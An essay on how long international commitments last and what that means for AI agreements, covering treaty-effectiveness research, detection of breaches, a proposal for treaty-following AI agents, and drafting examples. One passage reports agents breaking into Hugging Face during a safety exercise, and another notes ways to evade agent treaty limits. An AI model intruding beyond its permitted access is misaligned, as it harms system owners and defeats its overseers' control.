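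Nyarko's own results partly support her explanation. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, notes that executive agreements Congress approved after the negotiations may last about as long as treaties. The comparison is rough because Congress has approved few agreements this way. The shorter-lived executive agreements tend to rest on older statutes, which let presidents replace an agreement without a new vote, and this is an advantage for an adjustable commitment.

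### Do treaties change what governments do?

A treaty can stay in force without changing anyone's behaviour. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how treaties change behaviour and other outcomes in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties with more than two member countries, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 evaluations reported their results in enough detail to combine. These covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus.

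The evaluations measured outcomes ranging from child labour to trade, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts the studies on one scale, but a small effect in a very large dataset can produce as high a Z-statistic as a large effect in a small one.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiations also seemed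 to do better.

Poirier and Hoffman probably go too far in concluding that new treaties in the weaker fields are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement. They acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit, and an average can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol. It is also hard to count the wars or accidents that a security treaty prevented. The finding on transparency doesn't mean that an AI treaty can do without it, since governments can't punish a breach they don't know about.

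The review has two larger gaps for AI. It left out treaties between two countries, so it has no direct evidence on a deal between the United States and China. Neither the review nor Nyarko compared treaties with non-binding deals. Basel III and the Iran deal both lacked legal force, but only Basel III has lasted.

The researchers found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do, which would be encouraging for deals that skip ratification. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

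Political scientists have argued about this problem over a finance treaty. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade usually complied with it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged governments to accept the rule once they were ready to comply, and that the rule had done little. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found that the rule had an effect.

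High compliance can also mean that a treaty requires very little, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996. For example, every government could comply with a compute threshold set above the largest training run that any developer plans.

### What keeps a promise alive without a court

SALT II never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. Both countries nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's limits, and each had a reason to do so as long as the other did. They largely kept to the limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one in November 1986.

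Koremenos observes that this kind of reciprocity needs no formal punishment if each side can see what the other is doing. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. President Reagan didn't send the agreement to the Senate, but it outlasted the ABM Treaty, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices. The notices take almost no effort to send, both governments want to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, and each can watch for launches with its own satellites.

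How quickly the other side detects cheating matters as much as whether they detect it. Suppose a deal is worth c a month to a government and would otherwise last H months. Secretly breaking it brings the government an extra g a month until the other side notices, after D months, and ends the deal. The government gains gD and loses c(H − D), so cheating benefits it overall if D is longer than cH/(g + c). If g is three times c, the other side has to notice within a quarter of the deal's expected life to remove that benefit. That is six months for a two-year deal, but only two months if an election is eight months away and the next government will probably abandon the deal. For AI, the other side would have to notice even sooner, because a secretly trained model stays useful after others find out about it.

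Some breaches are much easier to see than others. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke a 1972 treaty on a far larger scale, but its laboratories looked like ordinary ones. Western governments learned the programme's full extent only after a scientist defected in 1989.

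A training run, like work in a laboratory, is hard to observe from outside. About 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly twelve days. A satellite can photograph the data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, other governments would need records of who holds the chips, access to the operator's logs, or employees willing to talk.

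A commitment can also survive because people at home benefit from it. In April 2017 President Trump nearly withdrew from the North American Free Trade Agreement. His agriculture secretary showed him a map of the places that would lose most, many of which had voted for him, and he renegotiated the agreement instead. An AI commitment's most likely defenders are auditors, the hospitals and banks that an unsafe model would harm, and developers that already test their models. These developers don't want rivals to save money by skipping the tests. Few of these groups yet have as much at stake as farmers who sell most of a crop to Mexico.

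Leaving can also be difficult in itself. In October 2018 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, objecting to rates that made it cheap to send small parcels from China to the United States. Outside the union, the United States would have had to arrange mail delivery with other countries separately. It stayed after the members agreed in September 2019 to let countries that receive a lot of mail set their own rates.

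A country that left an AI agreement would need to lose something comparable, such as warnings about incidents, other countries' test results or access to chips. Finke relies mainly on reputation to deter violations. He notes that a good reputation would be worth more if countries with advanced AI kept gaining from trade with countries without it, but he considers this uncertain.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

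*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments may soon use these agents widely in intelligence, logistics and military planning. Under the proposal, governments would design them to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

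Suppose two governments agree not to use agents to attack each other's power grids. It could work like this:

1. The governments settle on an official text, and each configures its agents to treat that text as a limit on their conduct. AI companies already use a similar technique when they train models to follow a written "constitution".
2. An official gives an agent a task. The agent compares the goal, and the steps it plans to take, with the treaty.
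3. If the goal is allowed but one of the steps isn't, the agent looks for another way.
4. If the goal itself would breach the treaty, the agent refuses.

The agents could interpret the text under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, or the treaty could set its own rules and create a body to settle disputes. The article also argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so a government couldn't blame the software.

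The article claims that such agents, if feasible, would give governments a "verifiable and self-executing" way to commit themselves. ("Self-executing" here means that the agents apply the treaty as they work, which is different from the term's meaning in American law.) Governments might be able to monitor each other's use of agents less intrusively, and the agents would be less likely to exploit loopholes. Promises to share the benefits of AI might also become more credible.

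If the agents looked up the treaty in an official online register, an adjusted limit could reach all of them within minutes. If developers had instead trained the old text into the models, they would have to retrain them or add an overriding instruction, and some agents would follow the old limit in the meantime.

The article treats the treaty as a stable, certified text. An adjustable treaty would need someone to certify each new version and the date it takes effect, and a rule for tasks that agents had already begun. If the treaty allowed opt-outs, different governments' agents would need different versions. A hacker who altered the register could change how every agent behaved.

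The most serious doubt is about verification. A government could show inspectors an agent that follows the treaty and then use another that doesn't, or have people do the forbidden work. Other governments would have to check which agents it really used, and that could be as intrusive as the monitoring the proposal is meant to avoid.

The agents might also fail without anyone cheating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety exercise, so nobody should assume an agent will stay within a limit just because its developer wants it to. An official could also get around a limit by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. And an agent can't detect that a training run has passed a compute threshold if its operators give it false figures.

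The proposal covers only agents that governments deploy, so it wouldn't stop a private company from training a model above an agreed limit. It would suit the Shenzhen understanding better, because a military agent could refuse to start an operation without human approval once the two governments had written down which operations need it.

### A checklist for a draft

A drafter can use six questions to judge how well a commitment is likely to hold.

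| Item | What to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which law lets each executive make this promise? | The promise covers private companies, but the executive cites only its general power over foreign affairs |
| Adjustment power | Who can change the limit, and how far? | Every change needs a new vote, or one official can loosen the limit alone |
| Reach to developers | Which domestic rule makes a developer comply? | The government would have to ask companies for a favour |
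| Detection | How would other governments learn of a breach, and how soon? | They would have to take the promising government's word for it |
| Notice | How much warning must a party give before it loosens a limit or leaves? | The others would have too little time to respond |
| Successor governments | What would the next government have to do to end the commitment? | It could simply do nothing, as with the sanctions waivers in the Iran deal |

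### A US-China promise to report incidents

Suppose the United States and China add a non-binding annex to their AI dialogue. Each promises to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent has broken into important computer systems in the other's territory.

Authority and adjustment power are the easy items, since neither executive needs a vote to make this promise or to revise it.

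The annex's weak point is that it doesn't ensure that developers report incidents to the federal government. Under the California and New York laws, companies report incidents to state offices, sometimes days later, so the federal government might learn of an incident too late for its warning to help anyone. It would still have kept its promise, because the 24 hours begin only when it learns of the incident. The annex needs a federal duty requiring developers to report incidents to the federal government, or at least an agreement with each large developer to do so.

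A broken promise to warn is easier to detect than most broken AI promises. The country under attack will often find the intrusion on its own and can then check whether a warning arrived. But it can't check for near misses that never crossed the border. Regular test messages would at least show that someone was answering at the other end.

Without a notice clause, either government could close the channel immediately. The annex should require thirty days' notice before closure and say that the channel stays open during other disputes. A new president could still let it lapse, but a published text and permanent staff would make that harder to do quietly. As with the missile launch notices agreed in 1988, keeping the promise would require little of either government, and the warnings could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

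### A shared compute threshold

A shared threshold would probably not last as long, even if the governments put it in a treaty. For example, the same two governments might promise to make developers test every model above 10²⁶ FLOP before release, with either government able to propose a new threshold by letter.

The American half of the deal fails because no existing statute clearly lets the president impose the tests. China already requires security assessments, so it might be able to carry out its half. But if the Chinese government saw American companies ignore the rule, it would have little reason to keep enforcing its own.

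The power to adjust needs limits too: a range for the number, and a slower procedure for raising it than for lowering it.

Signed test statements would let each government check the models that companies release, at least against what the companies claim, but not models that a company trains and uses only internally. Breaches would be even harder to detect if the governments later turned the threshold into a cap, because the training run itself would then be the breach and could finish in twelve days. The notice period should therefore reflect how long the other side needs to prepare a run of its own.

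The next American president takes office in January 2029. If Congress had put the testing duty in a statute, developers would still have to test even if that president left the deal. If the duty rested on voluntary agreements, a new administration could drop both the duty and the deal within days. A renewal date in mid-2029 would give the new president a few months to study the deal, but its text should keep the threshold in force unless a government formally rejects it.
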